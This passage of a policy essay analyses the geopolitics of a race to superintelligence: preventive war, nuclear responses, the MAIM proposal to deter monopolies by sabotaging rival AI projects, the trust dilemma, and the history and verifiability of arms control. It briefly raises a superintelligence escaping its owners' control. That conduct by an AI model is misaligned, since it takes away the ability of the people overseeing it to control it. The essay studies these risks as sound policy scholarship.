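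Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking the other over software research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not stop its development. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the three think leaders might take such a risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race could also make that dispute more dangerous.

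Fear could start such a war even if the advantage were imaginary. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon shares Winter-Levy and Lalwani's doubts about a disarming strike, but Karl Mueller of RAND points out that leaders act on what they believe. They cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead.

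### What the weaker side can do

Most states that fall behind look for something less drastic than war, and many have already begun.

The most common response is to enlarge or redesign the arsenal. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that limited missile defences. He announced successful tests of both in October 2025. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travelled part of the way around the Earth in orbit before gliding down, a route that could avoid American defences facing north. In a joint statement in May 2025, Putin and Xi Jinping called Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, "deeply destabilizing". Both governments had other reasons to modernise, but a bigger or more varied arsenal makes them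 more dangerous to attack, and it does not require anyone to act quickly.

A state that plans to **launch on warning** has to decide quickly. China has dug about 320 new missile silos in its northern deserts since about 2020, and missiles at fixed sites are least likely to be destroyed if crews fire them before an attack lands. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state in this position has to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, describe a night in September 1983 when sunlight on clouds caused Soviet satellites to signal the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had time to think and knew how the system could fail, and he correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

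Fear of losing its leaders can push a state toward riskier policies. A 2022 North Korean law orders an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. The law gives enemies a stronger reason not to kill the leader, but it also makes a false report of his death much more dangerous.

Attacking satellites appeals to a state whose opponent depends on them. A Russian diplomat told a UN committee in October 2022 that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Some military satellites also watch for nuclear launches, so an attack meant to stop drones or bombers could look like the start of a nuclear war.

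Alliances can make up for some weaknesses. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024, and North Korean troops were fighting Ukrainians within months. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025, eight days after Israel bombed Qatar, a close partner of the United States. But an alliance is useful only if the ally helps when needed. Russia signed a partnership treaty with Iran in January 2025, without a promise of mutual defence, and did not fight for Iran when Israel attacked that June.

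**Acquiring nuclear weapons** gives a weak state the most protection. North Korea makes this argument openly. In 2011, as NATO aircraft bombed Libya, its foreign ministry described the deal that had disarmed Qaddafi as a way of preparing an invasion. After a nuclear test in January 2016, its state news agency said that Saddam and Qaddafi fell because they had given up their nuclear programmes. Nobody has attacked North Korea, which had about 50 warheads in 2025 according to an estimate by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. Israel and the United States have attacked Iran twice since June 2025, when it had enriched uranium close to weapons grade but had no bomb.

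The three cases do not all support the same conclusion. North Korea could already devastate Seoul with artillery, and that threat protected it while it built a bomb. Iran stayed just short of a bomb for a long time, which gave its enemies both a motive and time to attack. A state starting from scratch today could expect to be attacked too, so deciding to build a bomb may provoke the attack the bomb is meant to prevent. States with a powerful protector, such as South Korea, would have less to fear while building one. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute in Seoul, about three quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

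### Sabotage as a system

The remaining response is to attack the technology before it is ready. Hendrycks and colleagues, who described the strategic monopoly that superintelligence might bring, expect states to do this and want to build a stable arrangement on it, which they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. A government that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by covertly spoiling the training of its models, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with physical attacks on data centres. Neither side would try to gain sole control, because both would expect this response.

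Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterward, as in nuclear deterrence. The main trigger is what Hendrycks calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. He expects this to take months to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond.

The most detailed criticism is *Refining MAIM* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt frontier AI development. Its first objection is that nobody can clearly tell when the trigger has been reached. AI already does some AI research, its share grows a little with each model, and even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. A foreign government would have to judge all this through spies. Jason Ross Arnold develops the same objection in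 AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), and Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that the victim might not know who had attacked it.

Another objection is that sabotage only delays a project. Developers save their work as they go and can restart from the last good copy. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both carried on. To do more than delay its rival, a state would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would bring it much closer to an ordinary war.

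Delay might be enough, though, if the aim is only to prevent a monopoly. Sabotage that delayed the United States by seven months would erase the lead that Pimpale credits it with. But the leader can also sabotage its rival, and if both lose seven months, the gap is unchanged.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states can deter one another without drawing an exact line. For example, no rival has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, and that gradual warnings are safer than a sudden attack by a frightened government.

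That last argument is strong if states are going to sabotage each other anyway. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that they will. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other with something close to paranoia. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify a war. This resembles the milder case in the example above, where B's chances fell slowly enough that it could wait.

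Mazarr also points out that the Cold War balance rested on neither side being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM needs both to remain open to attack. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe an awkward consequence, which is that laboratories would need enough security to keep out terrorists but not enough to keep out a rival government. Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own projects and society harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter attacks by making the AI industry more resilient.

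### Racing into a trap

If rivals may respond in all these ways, a state might do better not to seek dominance. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue this from the assumptions behind a race to build superintelligence. A government would race only if it believed that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, and that rival states understood this. But a rival that understood this would see the government's project as a threat to its survival and might attack.

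They consider three reasons rivals might not attack. The rivals might not have noticed the threat, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might keep its progress secret, but a project that size would be hard to hide because it needs enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. Or the rivals might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be too close to leave anyone time for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because the leader loses its lead if rivals can steal the work, and rivals have more reason to attack if they can't.

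Katzke and Futerman add that an AI able to overpower every army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and that the few people directing it could overthrow their own government. They conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

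With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The result depends heavily on what winning alone is worth:

| Value of racing alone | Confidence in the other's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| More than 10 | No amount is enough |

Supporters of racing would put themselves in one of the lower rows. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman concede that suspicion can be enough to make a government race. In one of their examples, a government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, so it builds one.

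Their argument therefore holds against anyone who claims both that superintelligence will bring dominance and that racing for it is safe. It is weaker against someone who expects a useful but temporary lead. It also depends on governments already being alarmed, and so far they do not seem to be. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model.

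### Can the leader reassure its rivals?

A state that wants technological dominance without a war has to convince its rivals that it will not use that dominance to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this and find two obstacles. Any penalty that would deter the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. And even if its present leaders are sincere, they may change their minds once they have that power, or their successors may not share their intentions.

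These obstacles make most ordinary signals unconvincing. A gesture of goodwill that requires sacrifice proves little, because an aggressive state would make the same sacrifice to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. A public promise puts the leader's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an enemy, and other countries might no longer be able to punish him.

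Patell and Guest think a deposit is more promising, since the leader would lose it only by breaking its promise. In the example with A and B, a deal worth 3.5 to B would give it 1 now and 2.5 next year, so A could gain 2.5 by breaking the deal next year. A deposit worth more than that would make A's promise believable. But somebody would have to hold the deposit and be able to keep it from a state that could overpower everyone.

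They also consider having developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide their models' behaviour, so that an AI would refuse to help conquer anyone. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, rivals could not easily check for secret models without the rule, and each model would have to pass the rule on to its successors. The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's much narrower conditions suggests that the US government would also resist such a rule.

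Full reassurance may be unnecessary, however. A rival will be unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether it would use it for conquest. Suppose B, from the same example, thinks each of these is 70% likely, so the chance of all three is 34%, and expects its position to stay the same otherwise. B would still attack, because it can tolerate a risk of only about 23%. If the leader's diplomacy lowered B's estimate of the chance of conquest to 40%, the combined risk would fall to just under 20%, and B would wait. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances alone, but a government deciding whether to go to war over an uncertain danger can hold back without being anywhere near certain that it is safe.

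In the collection that includes Fearon's chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before advanced AI arrives is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that haste makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but a state that fears sabotage or theft has good reason to hide its work.

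### Superiority as a source of peace

Some scholars have also long argued that dominance keeps the peace. *Hegemonic stability theory* holds that the international order is most stable when one state is clearly strongest. In 1973, the economist Charles Kindleberger made an economic version of the argument, blaming the depth of the Great Depression on the lack of a country able and willing to stabilise the world economy. A. F. K. Organski had argued in 1958 that major wars become likely when a challenger catches up with the leading state, and Robert Gilpin developed a related account in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981).

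William Wohlforth applied this reasoning to the United States in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He argued that the American lead in economic, military and technological power was so large that no other state could hope to take its place. Wars over leadership need a plausible challenger and wars of miscalculation need doubt about who is stronger, and he saw neither after 1991. Second-rank powers did better by cooperating with Washington than by forming a coalition that was bound to fail. He also expected the American presence to reduce rivalry between regional powers, which would not have to arm against one another.

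The great powers have not fought one another since Wohlforth wrote, but they had not done so for decades before that either, and nuclear weapons may be much of the reason. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro objected that Wohlforth had considered only great powers. The first two decades after the Cold War made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. Monteiro argued that one-sided power leaves small states that resist the leader with no patron to protect or restrain them, so they defy it alone and end up fighting it, or they seek nuclear weapons. Iraq, Serbia, Libya and now Iran all fit that description.

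Wohlforth and the theorists of preventive war can both be right, because he describes a lead that is already complete and they describe one that is still approaching. If B's chance of winning is already 5%, fighting this year is worth −0.5 to B, so B does better to accept whatever A offers. If B's chance is 40% today but will fall to 5% in a year, B attacks now.

The United States reached the position Wohlforth described without passing through that dangerous stage. It became the only superpower because the Soviet economy failed and the Soviet Union broke up, not because Washington was about to disarm it. Soviet leaders could let this happen without a war partly because they still had thousands of nuclear warheads, and nobody was going to invade. A lead built to cancel a rival's warheads would remove a safeguard that helped keep that transition peaceful.

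## Why would the leading state accept limits on its weapons?

Soviet leaders could count on their warheads to deter an attack in 1991 partly because the two superpowers had agreed in 1972 to build hardly any defences against missiles. The United States led in missile defence technology when it signed the agreement, and a leading state usually has good reason to refuse such limits. If one state has 1,000 missiles and its rival has 600, a limit of 600 each requires the leading state to give up 400 missiles and its rival to give up none.

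A treaty doesn't have to allow both sides the same number of weapons, however. An arms race costs both sides money, so, as with war, both would do better to agree in advance on the balance it would produce. If racing would leave the two states with 2,000 and 1,200 missiles, a treaty that stopped them at 1,000 and 600 would preserve the same ratio without the expense. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that even a government that believes in superiority should want it at the lowest price. They are puzzled that states so seldom make this bargain.

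### Ten battleships to six

In 1921 the United States was building what would have been the strongest battle fleet in the world. The next year, in the Washington Naval Treaty, it agreed to limit its battleships to 525,000 tons. Britain accepted the same limit and Japan accepted 315,000 tons, or six tons for every American ten. The ratio suited Washington, especially as Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships. US codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for six although its delegates were asking for seven.

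In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage close to home, as John Maurer explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). By Lanchester's square law, ten battleships have nearly three times the fighting strength of six equally good ones (100 against 36). But if only six of the ten were fit to fight after a long voyage with no strong base at the end, the two fleets would be even.

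The Washington Naval Treaty held back battleship building for more than a decade. In 1934 Japan, whose navy resented being allowed less tonnage than Britain and the United States, gave notice that it would leave. A leading state can get unequal limits by treaty, but they last only while the weaker side prefers them to an arms race.

### Limits on missile defence

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up in long-range missiles, while the United States had the better technology for shooting them down. President Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to build a system called Safeguard at twelve sites. The State Department wanted a ban on such systems, fearing that good defences would make a first strike more tempting.

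In August 1969 the Senate approved the first stage of Safeguard only by the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would never pay for all twelve sites, so they began to support strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would allow. When Congress later seemed more willing to fund sites, they asked for four American sites for every Soviet one, but the Soviet Union refused. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two sites, later cut to one.

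Maurer argues that the treaty succeeded because its American supporters wanted opposite things from it at different times. The diplomats got an immediate limit. The Pentagon kept the right to do research and insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had written in 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best."

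The companion agreement on offensive weapons, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), followed the same approach. It froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower limit when it was ahead in bombers and in the number of warheads on each missile, neither of which the agreement limited.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which it did in June 2002. Maurer sees this as the natural end of the Pentagon's plan, since the treaty had stalled Soviet and Russian defences while American research went on. The gain so far looks modest. America's 44 land-based interceptors are fewer than the 100 the treaty permitted, although the United States could not have used those 100 to defend the whole country. Meanwhile, Altmann (2020) writes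 in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order* that Russia and China have worked on hypersonic gliders that can fly around American defences.

### An unequal order that lasted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires even less of the leading states. It recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises never to build one and lets international inspectors check its civilian nuclear sites. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

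About 190 states accepted the terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of them couldn't have built a bomb quickly, and many had an ally with nuclear weapons. A state may also be safer in a region where no state has the bomb than in one where every state does. Only one member, North Korea, has left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

The nuclear powers have been slower to keep their side of the bargain. Love (2026), in *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical*, notes that none of them is negotiating on disarmament, and that the Trump administration says such talks must wait until conditions are ripe. Conetta (2005), in *Arms Control in an Age of Strategic and Military Revolution*, argued that American superiority was undermining the treaty, because precision weapons had made Washington readier to use force and so gave weaker states more reason to want weapons of mass destruction. North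 Korea was already asking for a promise of non-aggression in exchange for giving up its programme. By this argument, a leading state that wants others to forgo weapons of mass destruction has to accept some restraint in using its own weapons.

### When inspection becomes a danger

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because it is hard to check for cheating without endangering the state under inspection. Suppose B promises A that it won't build some weapon. A secret programme would cost B 1 each year and have a 20% chance of success. Success would be worth 30 to B, but B would lose benefits worth 10 if the deal collapsed, which would happen if B succeeded or if A caught it trying.

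On average, a year of cheating would bring B 5 (a 20% chance of 30, less 1). B will therefore keep its promise only if cheating carries at least a 50% chance of losing the 10. B would lose them in the 20% of cases where cheating succeeded, so A must be able to catch it in at least 37.5% of the other cases.

If A's spies and satellites can catch cheating often enough, the two states can sign a treaty without inspectors. If they can't, B can let inspectors in, and enough of them could catch any cheating. But inspectors looking for a hidden weapon also learn where the air defences are and how well B has armed its troops. A needs a 37.5% chance of catching cheating. Suppose that inspections good enough to catch it 30% of the time would already tell A enough to make an attack worthwhile. Then B can't safely allow the inspections A needs, so they can't make a deal, even though both would prefer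 one to an arms race.

Governments were able to limit battleships in the 1920s because the ships took years to build in open dockyards, where spies could count them. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so France wanted inspectors. Britain refused partly because inspectors would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

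In Iraq in the 1990s, the organisation that concealed Saddam's weapons programmes also guarded his life, and his palaces were large enough to hide a laboratory. American intelligence had placed agents in inspection teams while Washington was encouraging his overthrow. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed the inspectors to protect himself, though he no longer had the weapons they were looking for, and that Washington took the obstruction as proof that he still had them.

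The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it didn't want Soviet officials in its own factories. The two sides settled on a narrower system. At one missile plant in each country, inspectors watched the exits, and a sensor could show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The treaty eliminated 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones.

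A large lead in surveillance and precision strike can both ease and worsen this trade-off. Better satellites let the leader check compliance with a treaty without entering the other country, as they did for SALT. But a leader that can destroy whatever it locates gives its rival more reason to keep inspectors out, as in the dispute over Iran's uranium.

### What the leader can gain by signing

A treaty can preserve a lead that would otherwise shrink. If the ratio of weapons is ten to six today and the leading state expects it to be ten to nine in a decade, a treaty that fixes it at ten to six works in that state's favor. But a rival with the same expectation would rather wait. Maurer lists reasons the rival might still sign. It may forecast the race differently, it may get a different advantage in exchange, as Japan did, or its political leader may need an agreement for domestic reasons. A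 leading state that expects its advantage to grow has less reason to sign, so people who believe that AI will widen the American lead will tend to see limits as a mistake.

A leading state that wants to stay ahead may still accept limits if its officials doubt that voters will pay for an arms race, as American officials did in 1921 and 1969. The same doubt could lead the United States to accept limits again if Congress balks at the price of Golden Dome.

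The risk of accidents gives even a state that refuses to reduce its arsenal a reason to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for their warships when operating near each other. Neither agreement required either side to give up weapons. It is less clear that fear of accidents leads to limits on weapons. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more open to arms control.

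Leading states have been more willing to accept limits that reduce a shared hazard. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which reduced radioactive fallout. They left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably tell from earthquakes without on-site inspections. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which scatter debris in space. That December, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on others to make the same promise, and nine voted against, including Russia and China. The United States gave up little, since it had already shown that it could hit a satellite and kept its other ways of attacking one.

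Finally, limits can stop other states from getting a weapon at all, which is why Washington and Moscow worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. This motive isn't always enough either. A complete ban on nuclear tests would favour the United States, which has carried out more than 1,000, compared with China's 45. Yet the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, partly because senators doubted that anyone could detect small tests and worried that American warheads might not stay reliable without testing.

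### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each side make 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. The treaty expired in February 2026.

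President Putin had offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, but President Trump turned him down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When the six months ended in August, no dialogue was under way, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

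In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). A few days earlier Gennady Gatilov, a Russian envoy, had warned that American plans to put weapons in orbit endangered any talks on a successor treaty, according to *Атомный разрыв* (Fenin, 2026). Moscow has obvious reasons to blame Washington, but linking orbital weapons to arms control makes sense, because a state will be slower to cut its missiles if its rival may soon be able to shoot some of them down.

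On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the three leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The Arms Control Association said that the five main nuclear powers had made the same statement in 2022, and that their existing dialogue, begun in 2010, has produced no tangible results.

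China is the hardest state to bring into an agreement. It has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so it has less motive to accept limits, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). If all three halved their arsenals, China would have about 300 warheads and the others about 2,500 each. A common ceiling of 1,500 would let China more than double its arsenal while the other two destroyed about 70% of theirs. The Arms Control Association proposes that all five powers freeze the size of their forces, but that would keep China at a disadvantage of more than eight to one, far worse than the naval ratio Japan came to resent.

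### Orbit and autonomous weapons

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. It does not mention other weapons there, so interceptors, jammers and satellites that ram their targets are legal. It also does not provide for inspecting satellites, although it lets members visit one another's bases on the Moon.

Russia and China proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. The United States objected that nobody could verify it and that it did not cover missiles fired at satellites from the ground, which China had tested in 2007. Each side wanted to limit the weapons the other was better at. A UN working group on threats in space ended in 2023 without an agreed report, and a new one has a mandate until 2028. Russia's Security Council veto in 2024 strained even the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

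Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement by 2026. The General Assembly, which decides by majority, has moved faster. In December 2024, 166 of its members voted for more talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

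Altmann expected the militarily important states to prevent any ban under the convention. He thought supporters would have to make a treaty without them, as happened with landmines and cluster bombs. Such a treaty would not bind the states that are ahead. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be very hard to verify, because a software update can make a remote-controlled drone autonomous. Altmann suggests investigating attacks afterwards, which might work if armed forces had to keep records of who ordered each attack.

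### What inspectors could count

Any limit on the technologies that might give one state an unanswerable advantage would need something that outsiders could check.

| Limit on | What outsiders could count | What they could not easily tell |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors on land | Silos and large radars, from satellites | How well each interceptor works |
| Interceptors in orbit | Launches, objects in low orbit, tests against missiles | Whether a small satellite is an interceptor |
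| Other satellites | Nearly all of them, with their orbits and close approaches | What each one could do in a war |
| Computing power for military research | Advanced chips, data centres and their electricity use | What the chips are working on |

A limit on interceptors in orbit could protect a nuclear deterrent even if a few dozen were hidden. By the American Physical Society's figures, it takes 1,600 interceptors to stop one fast-burning North Korean missile, so a few dozen would pose little threat to a rival with hundreds of missiles. A limit meant to prevent a blockade of other countries' space launches would have to be much stricter, since about 70 interceptors might be enough to impose one.

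Inspectors could look at each payload before launch, but they would also learn about spy satellites. A sensor like the one at the INF factories might solve this if it measured only one feature, such as the proportion of fuel. An interceptor's rocket has to be about three quarters fuel by mass to gain 4 km a second with ordinary exhaust, which leaves the engine at about 3 km a second. Most satellites in low orbit carry a far smaller proportion.

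A cap on the number of satellites would be easy to check, but states would find it hard to accept because most satellites belong to businesses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma in which states want to restrain the military use of a technology without losing its civilian uses. Rules about behaviour avoid much of the problem. Governments could agree to keep a set distance from one another's satellites, and tracking stations in several countries could show who broke the rule.

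Inspectors could probably count a country's computing power, since few companies make advanced chips and large data centres use as much electricity as towns. If a secret military project used 1% of the country's chips, inspectors who examined 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of examining at least one of the project's chips. But they would have to recognise it, and a chip used to design a submarine detector may do much the same calculations as one used to design a medical scanner. Researchers have proposed that chips record samples of their work for inspectors to compare with what the owner declared. These records might reveal commercial and military secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

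A limit on total computing power would be easier to verify, but it would restrain medicine and business along with weapons. The leader would also give up the advantage most likely to last. For now, limits on military AI research are probably the hardest of the three to verify, though believers in technological dominance expect the most from that research.

### The Pope and the realists

Pope Leo XIV makes a moral argument against seeking dominance in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of formal teaching) about AI published in May 2026. He describes a "culture of power" in which the ability to dominate decides what states do. He writes that the claim that "might makes right" is replacing international law, and that it rests on a false realism that treats war as part of human nature. People who believe this stop looking for peace and ask only when to fight, so the belief helps cause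 the wars it predicts.

He also argues that AI speeds up decisions about killing and makes them less personal, which lowers the threshold for using force and makes it harder to say who is responsible. He therefore asks that people keep effective control of lethal decisions, that others be able to trace who made them, and that states agree on rules to curb the arms race. He rejects the belief that nuclear deterrence is indispensable, and calls on governments to replace the culture of power with a "culture of negotiation" that includes opponents they consider illegitimate. He allows self-defence only "in the strictest sense". Love notes that the encyclical does not name the war on Iran but does say that "it is much easier to start a war than to stop it."

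Realists reply that one side's good intentions do not restrain the other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that hostile governments won't limit the capabilities they consider critical to their aims, and that Washington tends to keep agreements long after its opponents have broken them. The institute draws on the strategist Colin Gray, who held that arms control is possible only between states that hardly need it. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, adds that the United States now faces two major nuclear opponents, and that one might exploit a US crisis with the other.

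Some of them also argue on moral grounds that if certain governments are more inclined to attack than others, the military superiority of peaceful states prevents wars, and a leader who gives it up puts other people's lives at risk. Leo rejects the division of the world into good and evil that this argument requires. Even people who accept that division must explain how to tell which state should lead, since every government considers itself peaceful.

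The historical record partly supports the realists. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. Washington accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. Yet the strong form of Gray's claim goes too far, because the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies when they agreed to SALT, the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty.

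Leo's "healthy realism" starts from interests, fears and the balance of power, and it requires "verifiable guarantees" rather than trust. The biological weapons convention had no inspections, so its failure isn't evidence against agreements with such guarantees. Leo and his critics disagree more about what to do while these guarantees are missing. The Trump administration would wait for better conditions, whereas Leo would start talking now. The INF negotiations are evidence for talking early. They began in 1980 and broke down in 1983, mostly for other reasons, but by then both sides had learned that they could not accept inspections anywhere at any time. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and Soviet policy changed, the negotiators already knew which problem they had to solve.
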